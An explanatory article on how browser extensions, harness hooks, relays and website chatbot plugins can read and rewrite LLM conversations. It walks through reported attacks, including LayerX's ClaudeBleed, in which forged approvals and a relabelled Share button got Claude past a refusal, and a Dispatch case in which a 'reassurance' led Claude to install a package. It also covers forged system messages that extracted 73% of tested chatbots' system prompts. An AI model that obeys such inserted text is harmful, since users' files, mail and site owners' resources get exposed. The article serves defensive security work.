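# Security risks of third-party components inside LLM conversation traffic

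## How a model conversation is assembled and where outside software can enter it

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and returns text. Other software usually sits between the model and its user, and some of it comes from third parties: browser extensions that work on the chat page, plugins that put a chatbot on a shop's website, small programs that run at set moments inside a coding agent, and services that forward requests to the company that runs the model. Programs in these places can read the messages of a conversation, and many can rewrite them. Such a program is an *inserted component* unless it has been declared to the model as a tool, which is a named function with a fixed interface that the model can call. The model has no reliable way to detect an inserted component.

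What an inserted component can do depends on where it sits, and on a few facts about how software puts a conversation together.

### The transcript of one repair

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing build, the step that turns a project's source code into a runnable program. The agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the program around the model that assembles its context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same outline applies to other coding agents.

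At each step the harness gives the model a *transcript*, an ordered list of messages. Every message has a *role*, a label that tells the model how much authority the message carries. *System* marks instructions from the company behind the model or the application, *user* marks requests from the person, *assistant* marks the model's own output, and *tool* marks whatever came back from a command or an outside service. OpenAI's interfaces add *developer*, which ranks between system and user. Simplified, the transcript of the repair might look like this:

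| | Role | Prose | Execution-bearing field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System or developer | Rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission | None |
| 2 | User | The working folder and the type of command line, filled in by the harness | None |
| 3 | User | The person's request to find out why the build fails and fix it | None |
| 4 | Assistant | A remark that running the build comes first | Tool: shell. Argument: the build command |
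| 5 | Tool | The error text: the project asks for version 4.2 of a date library, which does not exist | None |
| 6 | Assistant | An explanation that 4.1 is the newest version | Tool: file editor. Arguments: the project's dependency list, "4.2" to "4.1" |
| 7 | Tool | Confirmation of the edit | None |
| 8 | Assistant | A remark that the build needs another run | Tool: shell. Argument: the build command |
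| 9 | Tool | A success message | None |
| 10 | Assistant | A report that the build works again | None |

The last column holds the *execution-bearing fields*, the parts of the model's response that software acts on. Here each is a *tool call*, a structured request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) writes a response as r = (x, c), where x is the prose that a developer reads and c is the execution-bearing field, and notes that the agent's next action depends on c. In row 6, the explanation could be muddled or missing and the harness would still make the same edit. The reverse matters more for security. If something changes "4.1" to another value but leaves the explanation alone, the harness writes the new value into the file, and a person who reads only the prose sees nothing odd.

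*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 coding-agent harnesses, divides this loop into five stages. The harness assembles the context, the model plans an action, the harness authorises it, the harness runs it or routes it elsewhere, and the result updates the context for the next pass. Rows 4 and 5 are one pass. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, as in row 10. It may repeat many times before then; Bolin says one turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

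Row 2 carries the user label although the person never typed it. Codex does the same. According to Bolin, its user messages include a description of the local environment and standing instructions that the harness gathers from several sources. So even in a session with no third-party software, the harness assigns the "user" label, and the person may not have written the text under it.

The labels also differ between providers. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four common request formats. OpenAI's older format puts a tool result in its own message, whereas Anthropic's puts it inside a user message, in a block marked as a tool result. The error text in row 5 ranks as tool output while it is in that block, but it would rank as user input if it were placed beside the block in the same message. Software that handles messages on their way to the model can therefore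 change how a text ranks without changing its wording.

### Why the history travels with every request

The model retains nothing from row 3 when it generates row 6, so the client (here the harness) resends the earlier messages with each request. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes this as the default, and OpenAI's guide to conversation state likewise describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless.

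In the repair, the harness sends three messages and receives row 4, then sends five and receives row 6, then sends seven, then nine. It sends 24 messages in total for a transcript of ten, including the person's request four times. Bolin concedes that the volume of data grows quadratically but defends the design because it lets the provider's servers treat each request on its own and lets customers choose to have the provider retain none of their data. Sending messages also takes few resources compared with running the model, and the provider can reuse its earlier computation if the beginning of the transcript has not changed.

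The security risk arises because the client holds the conversation history. Anthropic states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude"; a developer can write them, for example to show the model the answer format it should follow. The provider therefore does not treat the assistant label as proof of authorship. If a component edits row 5 before the third request, the model receives a different error message from the one it reacted to in row 6, and it receives only the new version. On Anthropic's recent models, a request may also contain a new system message partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the system instructions at the top. Any software that can edit the message list before it reaches the provider can in principle add one.

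In the Codex setup that Bolin describes, OpenAI's server supplies the topmost system message, so the client controls only what comes below it, including the list of tools. Codex also sends back the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, which the client cannot read.

Both companies now also offer to store the conversation history themselves. OpenAI lets a client refer to a previous response by an identifier or store the conversation as a lasting object, and it saves responses for 30 days unless the developer turns this off. Anthropic's version, still in beta, drops a thread five minutes after its last request. As of January 2026, Codex did not use OpenAI's identifier. Server-side storage should make old messages harder to rewrite, but it doesn't protect the newest message or the returning response, which still pass through any software between the client and the provider.

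### How models rank what they read

Providers train their models to give the roles different weight. OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level and that, in a conflict, the model should follow the instruction with the higher level. Under the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), models should obey users and developers by default, except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. Tool output has no authority by default, according to He and colleagues. Anthropic publishes a related ranking that it describes as less strict.

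Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, turn the ranking into a procedure. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses. Go down the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

Each role can further narrow the choice of responses but cannot restore an option that a higher role has ruled out. If row 1 confines the agent to the project folder and row 5 contains an instruction to edit a file elsewhere, no response can satisfy both, so the instruction in row 5 does not apply.

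That would be *prompt injection*, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. Read literally, though, the formula stops only injections that conflict with an instruction of higher authority. An instruction in the error text to add a second, unrelated library conflicts with no rule in row 1 and arguably not with the request in row 3. The Model Spec closes this gap in theory, because by default it gives tool output no authority.

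The model still has to use judgement, because error messages often contain advice that the user would want it to take, such as a command that installs a missing package. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues more generally that a message is not inherently an instruction or data. In its example, the same email is harmless content in one context and an order to leak project details in another.

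Guo and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, on tasks in which a high-ranking message sets a rule and a short program checks whether the answer follows it. An attacking model wrote lower-ranking messages meant to make the model break the rule, tried them during training and revised them, while reinforcement learning rewarded answers that kept to the rule. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. This is a real gain, but these testers still succeeded about 12% of the time after training aimed at this problem. The figures are OpenAI's own, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5-Mini, so they are better evidence about the method than about today's best systems.

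Training a model to follow the ranking more reliably would not stop inserted components from exploiting it. The ranking assumes, as He and colleagues put it, that the role labels reflect where the content really came from. If a component adds a sentence to row 3, that sentence is labeled as the user's, and a model that follows the ranking perfectly will treat it as the user's request.

### Declared tools and their own history

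The shell and the file editor in the example are declared tools. In Codex, each request includes a list of tool definitions. A typical definition gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The model decides whether to call the tool. The transcript records the call with an identifier and the result with the same identifier, marked as tool output. A reader can later see the model's call to run the build command in row 4 and the resulting error in row 5.

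The model never receives a description of an inserted component and never calls it, so it cannot decline to call it. Text that the component adds takes the role of the message it is inserted into, which can rank much higher than the role the same text would have if a declared tool returned it.

Declared tools can still be unsafe. Codex's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs commands, covers only its built-in shell tool. Bolin says that tools from servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, have to enforce their own guardrails. These servers can also change their list of tools during a session.

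*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024), an early study of what can go wrong, examined 268 ChatGPT plugins in June and July 2023. Plugins were OpenAI's first system for connecting outside services, and they worked much like today's declared tools. A developer supplied a manifest with one description for people and another for the model, plus a specification of the requests the service accepted. ChatGPT read the description, chose the plugin when a user's request seemed to fit, called the service and wrote a reply based on the result. All traffic between user and plugin went through the platform, except for a few steps such as logging in.

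Iqbal and colleagues read the manifests and specifications, then installed the plugins that looked suspicious and tried them. They counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account with another service, and 12 that could capture requests meant for a different plugin. They stress that bugs or careless design could explain these findings, and they did not accuse the developers of attacks.

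The researchers' most relevant case is AMZPRO, a ChatGPT plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions. Its description included an instruction to always reply in English. When the plugin was switched on but never used, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even when the user wrote in another language. The description alone had this effect because the platform had placed it in the model's context. OpenAI concluded that the issues the researchers reported posed no security risk to the platform, but the researchers disagreed. OpenAI has since replaced plugins with other mechanisms.

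A declared tool can thus steer a conversation without being called. But the sentence that did so was in a manifest that Iqbal and colleagues could download and read, and the platform knew which plugin had supplied it. If an inserted component added the same sentence to a user's message, the platform would have no manifest to check and nothing linking the sentence to its source.

### Four positions around the same repair

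If the user works with the agent in a browser, a **browser extension** with access to the page can read the request in row 3 as the user types it and add to it before the page sends it. The extension can also change the report in row 10 after it arrives. It is normally not involved in the steps between, when the harness runs commands on another machine.

The **website chatbot plugin** belongs to a separate conversation. Suppose the user asks the support chatbot on the date library company's website which version to install. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs for such chatbots. In one, the website's own server contacts the model provider with an access key that the site's owner pays for. In the other, the plugin's vendor manages the connection to the provider for a fee. In both designs, the plugin assembles the transcript, including the system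 message and any material it has collected from the site. Some plugins store the history in the visitor's browser, where it can be forged. If the user copies the chatbot's answer into the coding agent, the unvetted text becomes part of a user message and carries the user's authority.

A **hook** is a command or function that a harness runs automatically at a set event, such as before a tool call. A hook that runs between row 6 and the edit receives the file and the new version number before the edit happens. Depending on the harness, it may also be able to block the edit or change its arguments. Users install hooks themselves, but a hook can also come with a project that someone else wrote. Some harnesses therefore ask whether the user trusts a project before loading its configuration and programs. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms, including this check and an audit log.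 Across all ten, about half of the implementations they could confirm were off by default.

A **relay**, also called a router or gateway, is a service between client and provider that decrypts, forwards and can alter requests and responses. It enters the conversation through a setting, such as the one in Codex that lets the user choose the address to which requests are sent. People use relays to save money, get around regional restrictions or manage several providers in one place. The connections on both sides of the relay are encrypted, but the relay itself handles plain text, so it can read and alter all ten rows of the repair, including the execution-bearing fields.

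| Position | What it can read | What it can write | Who let it in | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension on the chat page | What the page shows and what the person types there | The request before it leaves; the answer as displayed | The person, by installing it and granting access to the page | The provider's copy shows an altered request as the user's own words. A change to the display alone does not appear there |
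| Website chatbot plugin | The visitor's conversation and the site content it collects | The system message, the history, the added content and the answer | The site's owner; the visitor has no say | Logs at the website or the plugin's vendor, and possibly a copy at the model provider |
| Harness hook | The data for its event, such as a tool call's name and arguments; often files on the machine too | Depending on the harness, a verdict on the action, changed arguments or added text | The user, or the author of a project that the user chose to trust | Whatever the harness logs, which may show the outcome without naming the hook |
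| Relay | Every request and response that passes through it | Any message or field, in both directions | The user or an employer, by setting its address | The provider can log what the relay forwarded, and the harness what it returned. Only the relay's operator holds both versions in one place |

One user's request might pass through an extension, a hook and a relay before it reaches the model, and the transcript would still contain only the four usual kinds of label.

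## Browser extensions that read and alter chat pages

When a browser loads a web page, it builds the *document object model* (DOM), a tree of objects that represents everything on the page, including headings, buttons and text fields. Scripts running in the page can read and change these objects, and the browser updates the display to match. A chat box is a text field in this tree, and the model's answer is a block of text elsewhere in it. The browser gives a text field no extra protection when its contents are going to a language model.

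An extension can add its own scripts to a page. According to Google's Chrome documentation, these *content scripts* use the DOM to read pages, change them and pass information to the extension. On a chat page, such a script can read the text field and add to it before the page sends the message, then copy or change the answer when it appears.

Some extensions intercept the page's traffic. By default, Chrome runs a content script in an *isolated world*, where the script shares the DOM with the page but cannot access the page's own functions. Chromium's *Add main world injections for dynamic content scripts*, a change to the open-source code behind Chrome, let extensions use the *main world*, where a script runs as part of the page. There it can replace the functions the page uses to send and receive data, so every prompt and answer passes through the extension's code first.

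### The permissions an extension needs

LayerX, which sells browser security software, claimed in 2025 that any extension can read and write prompts "even without any special permissions", but this is true only in a narrow sense.

Each extension comes with a manifest, a file that lists what it wants access to. According to Google's *Declare permissions*, a content script listed in the manifest doesn't need a host permission, which gives an extension access to named websites. The manifest's "permissions" field can therefore stay empty. But the manifest must still list the sites where the script will run, and Google counts that list as a separate category of permission that can trigger a warning. In Google's older guide, *Declare permissions and warn users*, the warning for access to a single site reads "Read and change your data on", followed by the site's name.

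| How the script gets onto the chat page | What the extension declares | What Chrome tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome runs it automatically on listed sites | The list of sites | A warning about access to those sites |
| The extension adds it while running | The "scripting" permission and access to the site | Nothing about "scripting", but a warning about the site |
| The extension adds it after the user clicks on the extension | "Scripting" and "activeTab" | Nothing; the access ends when the tab closes or moves to another page |

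So LayerX's claim holds if access to a site does not count as a permission. LayerX itself says the extension needs "scripting access to the DOM", which the site list provides. The last route in the table triggers no warning, but it requires the user to click on the extension while the chat page is open. According to the older guide, Chrome also shows no warnings for an extension loaded from an unpacked folder, which is a common way to test one. A demonstration can therefore run without warnings that users would see if they installed the same code from the store.

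Permission warnings may not help much. Ad blockers and VPN extensions often ask to read and change data on every website, and the warning doesn't make clear that this includes chatbot conversations. If an update adds a permission that carries a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. But an extension that already has access to every website can start reading chat pages after an update without triggering that check.

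### LayerX's man-in-the-prompt tests

LayerX called its method "man-in-the-prompt". SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek among the products tested. LayerX published demonstrations for ChatGPT and Gemini.

In the ChatGPT demonstration, the extension received a question from a server the researchers controlled, opened ChatGPT in a background tab and submitted the question there. It sent the answer to an outside log and then deleted the chat so that it didn't appear in the user's history. Opening the background tab needs no special permission either, since extensions can usually open and manage tabs without declaring one, according to Google's list of permissions.

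The Gemini demonstration used Google's side panel in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications. The panel is part of the page's DOM, so an extension with a script on the page could put a question into it, even when the user had closed the panel. Gemini could then search everything the user had permission to open, including files colleagues had shared. LayerX says its extension retrieved confidential files this way and sent them out.

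In both demonstrations, an extension asks its own questions in the user's name. Neither changed a question the user had typed, although LayerX says extensions can do this too. Better evidence for that comes from ordinary products LayerX mentions, such as Prompt Archer and Prompt Manager, which are advertised as tools for reading, storing and writing prompts. LayerX does not report how many attempts it made or how often they succeeded. It also argues that companies' internal chatbots are the most exposed, because they hold confidential material and their designers tend to assume that anyone who can reach them is a trusted employee. That is plausible, but neither published demonstration used an internal chatbot.

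LayerX reported its findings to Google, which replied that they did not amount to a software vulnerability. LayerX told SecurityWeek that it agreed to the extent that the problem did not call for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Google has a point under the browser's rules, because the user gave the extension access to the page and the extension used it. But with Gemini in the page, that access now exposes more data: a script that could previously read the messages loaded on a mail page can also ask for a summary of documents the user has never opened.

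### How other extensions gave orders to Claude

The risk is greater when the assistant can act as well as answer. Claude in Chrome, an extension from Anthropic, puts Claude in a browser side panel, where it can open pages, click buttons and type, using the accounts the user is logged in to. The extension also accepts messages from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. One type, built for an introductory tour, contained a prompt for Claude to carry out.

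Koi, which sells software for monitoring extensions, found in December 2025 that the Claude in Chrome extension accepted prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA, a test that tells people from bots, made by Arkose Labs. An old version of the CAPTCHA was still online, and a flaw in it let outsiders run scripts on that subdomain. A malicious website could load the old version in an invisible frame and run a script there that sent Claude a prompt, which appeared to come from the user. Koi named the attack ShadowPrompt. It required no malicious extension, and the victim only had to visit the website.

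Anthropic confirmed the report within a day. On 15 January 2026 it released a fix that accepted messages only from claude.ai itself, not its subdomains. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA in February, and Koi retested on 24 February and found the problem resolved.

The January fix made the check stricter, but it still relied on a message's *origin*, the web address of the page that sent it. In April 2026, LayerX showed that this was not enough. If another extension runs a script in the main world of a claude.ai page, the script's messages have the origin claude.ai. Claude in Chrome could not tell them from messages sent by Anthropic's own code, and it passed the prompts in them to Claude. LayerX called this flaw ClaudeBleed.

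Claude normally asks for confirmation before a sensitive step such as sending an email. LayerX's extension supplied the confirmation itself, repeating its approval until Claude went ahead. This worked because the approval was not tied to a specific action. Claude still refused some requests, such as sharing an organisation's file with an outsider. The researchers got around this by changing the page Claude was viewing. They removed words such as "private", gave the Share button a harmless label and told Claude to click the button with that label.

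LayerX says its extension used these methods to share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email, and take source code from a private repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store their projects. In another test, the extension had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message. LayerX again describes the extension as having "zero" permissions. The same objection applies, because its manifest must have named claude.ai, and it presumably also needed a script on another site to relabel a button there.

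LayerX reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 April. By LayerX's account, Anthropic replied the next day that someone had already reported the issue and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that part but added an approval step in the side panel, which other extensions cannot click. LayerX found that the attack still worked when the user had turned on Claude in Chrome's "Act without asking" mode. It also found that an attacker could open a second side panel session that behaved as if this mode were on, whatever the user had chosen. @IT's *Claude拡張機能に深刻な脆弱性 無権限でAI操作を乗っ取り可能* (2026) dates LayerX's publication to 7 May.

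Most of the detail comes from LayerX, which has a product to sell. Press coverage does little to confirm its claims. *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* (Shrivastava) attributes them to LayerX and another news report. Anthropic's reply, as LayerX quotes it, is better support because it implies that someone else had found the flaw first. In July, *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a warning from another company, Manifold Security, that a short script could still get Claude to perform tasks involving Gmail and calendars. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* advised users to turn off "Act without asking" and to consider disabling the extension on machines that handle sensitive mail until Anthropic shipped a more complete fix.

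### The same mistake in other products

Several browsers with built-in assistants had a similar weakness. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes tests in which the company Forever Security used a single extension against Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In each product, the model runs on the vendor's servers, while another part of the assistant runs in the browser and can see the screen or take actions. The browser part accepts commands from one trusted web page. Forever Security's extension inserted its own code into that page and used it to send commands.

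In every product except Chrome, the extension could direct the assistant's actions. In Chrome and Comet it could read files on the computer, and in Chrome it could also turn on the camera and microphone. It needed two common permissions, one for changing web pages and one for changing network traffic. Google lists the warning for the second as "Block content on any page", which most people would probably take to describe an ad blocker.

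Two of the five findings have outside confirmation. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated it 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw, rated 4.2, in July. The evidence for the other three is Forever Security's own account, although the company says all five vendors paid it a reward, including $600 for the Claude finding. These were demonstrations, and The Hacker News reports no attacks on real users.

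*ThisBash Escape*, Weizman's Forever Security report of 4 November 2026, extended the method from the browser to the user's computer. Claude Dispatch let users send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. Dispatch worked through an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai, so an extension that controlled the page could use it too. Weizman's extension sent four prewritten prompts and clicked the "Allow" buttons automatically. When Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package, the extension sent a reassurance in the user's name, and Claude installed the package. In the test, the package only opened the calculator.

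The commands can run on a different computer from the one with the extension. If an employee uses the same Claude account at home and on a work laptop, an extension in the home browser can run commands on the laptop. Weizman reported this to Anthropic in May. Anthropic accepted the report and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. He argues that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, have the same weakness because they also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

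### Extensions that copied conversations

The cases that involved real users are simpler. In these, extensions copied conversations and sent them away.

Urban VPN Proxy is a free Chrome extension with more than 6 million users. In December 2025, Koi reported that version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025, had begun collecting conversations from ten chatbot services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a user opened one of these services, the extension added a script that replaced the page's network functions and captured each prompt and answer, along with the time and the conversation's identifier. The extension sent this data to the publisher's servers whether or not the VPN was on, and users could stop it only by removing the extension.

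Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the publisher in the Chrome and Edge stores. It added up the stores' user figures to get a total of more than 8 million, which includes people who have the extensions but may never use a chatbot. All but one of the eight listings carried a "Featured" badge, which Google says it awards only after a review.

OECD's *Urban VPN Chrome Extension Secretly Harvests Millions of AI Chatbot Conversations* (2025), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, says that the extension took the data without consent. Koi's more careful report notes that the consent screen did mention "ChatAI communication" but presented the collection as a form of protection. The privacy policy said that the company disclosed prompts for marketing analytics and shared browsing data with an affiliated data broker, BiScience, but the store page declared that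 the developer did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. People who had installed the extension before July 2025 received the new code through an automatic update and never saw the revised consent screen. If Chrome's update rule worked as documented, the new code must have relied on access that these users had already granted. CyberInsider asked Urban VPN for comment but had received no reply by publication.

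OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two extensions that read the DOM instead. Both copied a legitimate AI sidebar from the company AITOPIA and worked as users expected. They asked for consent to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". After the user agreed, they located the conversation on the ChatGPT or DeepSeek page and copied its text. Every 30 minutes they sent this text and the addresses of the user's open tabs to an outside server. Removing one extension opened the store page of the other.

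One of the two extensions had about 600,000 users and a "Featured" badge, and the other had about 300,000 users. OX Security reported them to Google on 29 December 2025, and both were still in the Chrome Web Store when the company wrote its report. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026), published on 27 January, says they were gone by then. According to Hackread's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Found Collecting ChatGPT and DeepSeek Data from 900,000 Users*, such cases had become common enough that researchers at Secure Annex named them "prompt poaching".

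Neither Koi nor OX Security reports that these extensions changed a prompt or an answer, although Urban VPN's extension could have, since every request passed through its code before leaving the page. The evidence for copying is therefore much stronger than the evidence for tampering, which comes from demonstrations. Tampering may also be harder to detect, because an altered prompt looks like the user's own.

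### Defences in the browser

A company that manages its employees' browsers can restrict them to a list of approved extensions. This keeps out unknown software, but it might well have let Urban VPN through, because that extension had a badge from Google, an average rating of 4.7 stars and, before July 2025, no code for collecting chats. Approval should therefore apply to a particular version, and someone should examine each update before employees get it. Plugins for coding agents raise the same problem when an update lets them do more. LayerX recommends judging extensions by what they do when they run, and it sells software for this. The advice is still sound, because the permissions would not have shown what Urban VPN's update did, whereas Koi could see it in the code.

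Limiting which sites an extension can reach helps more. An extension without access to a chat service's site cannot read the DOM there. Chrome lets developers request access to a site when the user needs a feature, and the "activeTab" permission limits access to one tab after a click. A screenshot tool can work this way, but an ad blocker has to run on nearly every page, so the cautious choice is to use chat assistants in a browser profile without such extensions. Company rules of this kind do not cover an employee's home browser, where the attack Weizman describes could begin.

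Makers of assistants can check who is sending a command. LayerX recommends that Claude in Chrome accept messages only from specified extensions, or require a signed token with each message. It also recommends that each approval cover only one action and work only once. The token is the weaker option if the web page holds it, because a script in the page's main world may also be able to use it. Approval prompts are more reliable when they appear outside the page. LayerX could not click the new prompts in Claude's side panel, but Weizman's extension clicked the "Allow" buttons on claude.ai. The prompt should also describe the action's real effect, for example that a file will become visible to an outsider, since an extension can change the button's label. Signed responses would not stop an extension from altering the answer on the screen after the browser has checked the signature.

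Many companies also inspect network traffic for confidential data. LayerX says that the usual products cannot detect what happens in the DOM, and this is correct for inserted prompts. Even a system that decrypts the traffic receives an ordinary request from the employee's browser to a familiar service, and it cannot distinguish the words the employee typed from those an extension inserted. Blocking chatbot sites does not protect internal tools that employees are supposed to use.

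Network monitoring can still catch some of the copying. Urban VPN's extensions and the two that OX Security found sent the data they copied to their own servers, and a company can block those addresses once researchers publish them. The ClaudeBleed tests left less evidence in network traffic. When Claude shared the Google Drive file, the employee's browser contacted only Google, and the outsider could then open the file from Google's servers.

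## Website chatbot plugins that accept forged conversation history

The owner of a company's website chooses its chatbot software, often a third-party plugin, whereas a browser extension can reach a conversation because the user installed it. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 such plugins and found that eight let any visitor rewrite the conversation history before it reached the model. The attacker in this case is a visitor, and the victim is usually the site's owner.

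Seven of the 17 plugins work only with WordPress, the most common software for building websites. The researchers searched the WordPress marketplace for ChatGPT chatbots and got 116 results. They dropped plugins with fewer than 50 installations, plugins that site owners could not customise with their own data, and several other groups. The other ten are commercial products that work on any website, which the researchers found through search engines and comparison articles. They left out large enterprise services such as Zendesk, which they considered less prone to these problems.

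To count the sites that use the plugins, researchers searched an August 2024 archive of the public web for traces that each plugin leaves in a page's code. They found 10,417 sites, though not all had a working chatbot, and 17,474 in an archive from April 2025. Most are small, but 783 of the August sites ranked among the top million on the web, and the full list included local governments, universities and international airports.

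### History in the visitor's browser

The flaw appeared in both WordPress plugins, which run on the site's own server, and commercial plugins, which go through the plugin company's servers. Whether a plugin has the flaw depends on where it stores the conversation between turns.

Three plugins keep a connection to the browser open for the whole chat and track the messages that way. The other 14 send each message as a separate web request, so they have to store the history somewhere. Some store it on the site's or the plugin company's server, and some use the model provider's storage. Eight leave it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of it back with every new message.

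The support chatbot on the date library company's website can show what goes wrong:

1. A visitor asks which version to install. The plugin's server adds the site's system message and sends both to the model.
2. The model answers that 4.1 is the newest version. The server passes the answer on and keeps no copy that it will use later. The browser now holds the question and the answer, each with its role label.
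3. The visitor asks something else, and the browser prepares a request with the two old messages and the new one.
4. The visitor edits this request before it leaves. They can change "4.1" to another number, add an answer that the model never gave, or add a message with the label "system".
5. The server has nothing to compare the list with. It adds the site's real system message and forwards the rest, with the labels the visitor chose.

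The model then receives what looks like a second set of instructions from the site's owner. Seven of the eight plugins accepted forged system and assistant messages, and the eighth accepted forged assistant messages only. None showed the forged messages in the owner's dashboard.

Training models to give some roles priority over others offers little protection against forged history. Kaya and colleagues explain that when an attacker changes a message's label from "user" to "system", the same text no longer resembles anything the model learned to resist.

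The researchers also tried the method on 300 randomly chosen live sites that used the most popular plugin, asking each chatbot to reveal its system message. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56% and a forged assistant message on 55%. In total, 219 chatbots (73%) revealed their system messages. The researchers had no originals for comparison and judged by hand whether each answer looked genuine, so a few may be made up. Most of the system messages closely followed the plugin's own templates, and 97% included an instruction to refuse questions outside the chatbot's job.

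### Forged messages against eleven models

For controlled tests, the researchers built a copy of a shop chatbot, loaded it with 35 product pages from a water bottle company, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used three system messages modelled on those from live sites. The loose one instructed the chatbot to act as a sales agent, the hardened one also instructed it to refuse unrelated tasks, and the strictest one explicitly forbade programming.

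In one attack, the visitor tried to make the sales chatbot write a short program. This matters because the chatbot's owner pays for each request, and criminals already resell access to language models that other people pay for. In another attack, the visitor tried to misuse a tool that posts alerts to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The chatbot was supposed to alert one channel when a customer mentioned certain topics, but the visitor wanted it to post a web link to a company-wide channel.

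The table shows each attack's success rate, averaged over each provider's models. The researchers ran every combination ten times per model.

| Provider and role of the attacker's message | Program: loose | Program: hardened | Program: strictest | Slack: loose | Slack: hardened | Slack: strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, system | 98% | 62% | 24% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI, assistant | 52% | 22% | 0% | 4% | 34% | 36% |
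| OpenAI, user | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Anthropic, assistant | 33% | 33% | 0% | 73% | 90% | 100% |
| Anthropic, user | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| Google, assistant | 97% | 70% | 57% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Google, user | 37% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kaya and colleagues summarise the success rate for unauthorised tasks as 25 to 100% when a plugin breaks the role boundaries and 0 to 25% when it keeps them. They estimate that forging the history makes unintended behaviour three to eight times more likely. The figures are rough, and some averages fall outside these ranges. For example, the 37% average for Google's user messages comes almost entirely from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the program in all ten runs.

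Stricter system messages made the programming request much less likely to succeed. With the strictest one, no ordinary user message succeeded on any model, but forged system messages still worked on two of OpenAI's five models, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the program every time. The same system messages did not protect the Slack tool, and some attack success rates rose. Evidently, a rule about which tasks the chatbot may do doesn't protect the instructions on when to call a tool and with which arguments.

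The table has no system rows for Anthropic and Google because their models accepted only one system message, at the top, and usually returned an error if a plugin sent another. Anthropic's newer models accept system messages partway through a conversation, so plugins that use them may no longer face that obstacle. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025 and have newer successors. The researchers used simple attacks rather than developing new methods or testing advanced ones. For each goal, they wrote five versions of the injected text and used the one that worked best in trials on some of the models. The differences between roles are therefore more informative than the success rates.

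### Customer reviews in the system message

Another flaw lets attackers interfere with other visitors' conversations. Most of the plugins can copy text from the site's pages so that the chatbot can answer questions about products. When a visitor asks a question, the plugin finds relevant passages and adds them to the transcript, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). In 15 of the 17 plugins, the copying tool took everything visible on the page, including reviews and comments from strangers. An attacker can post a review that contains instructions, and the plugin may later pass it to the model during someone else's conversation.

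The tool role would suit the copied text, since models give that role the least authority, but only one of the 15 plugins used it. Seven inserted the text as system messages, four as assistant messages and three as user messages. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers could not read the requests to the provider, so they asked the chatbot which role the text had and took the majority of five answers. This method gave the right result on plugins where they could check it.

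The researchers did not post anything malicious on real sites. To measure exposure, they picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin and looked for existing reviews, which 36 of the shops showed on their product pages. When the researchers asked about a particular customer's complaint, 13 of the chatbots gave details from the review, which is the source of the study's figure of about 13% of shops. That figure is probably too low for this plugin, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots declined to discuss customers. It may not hold for other plugins.

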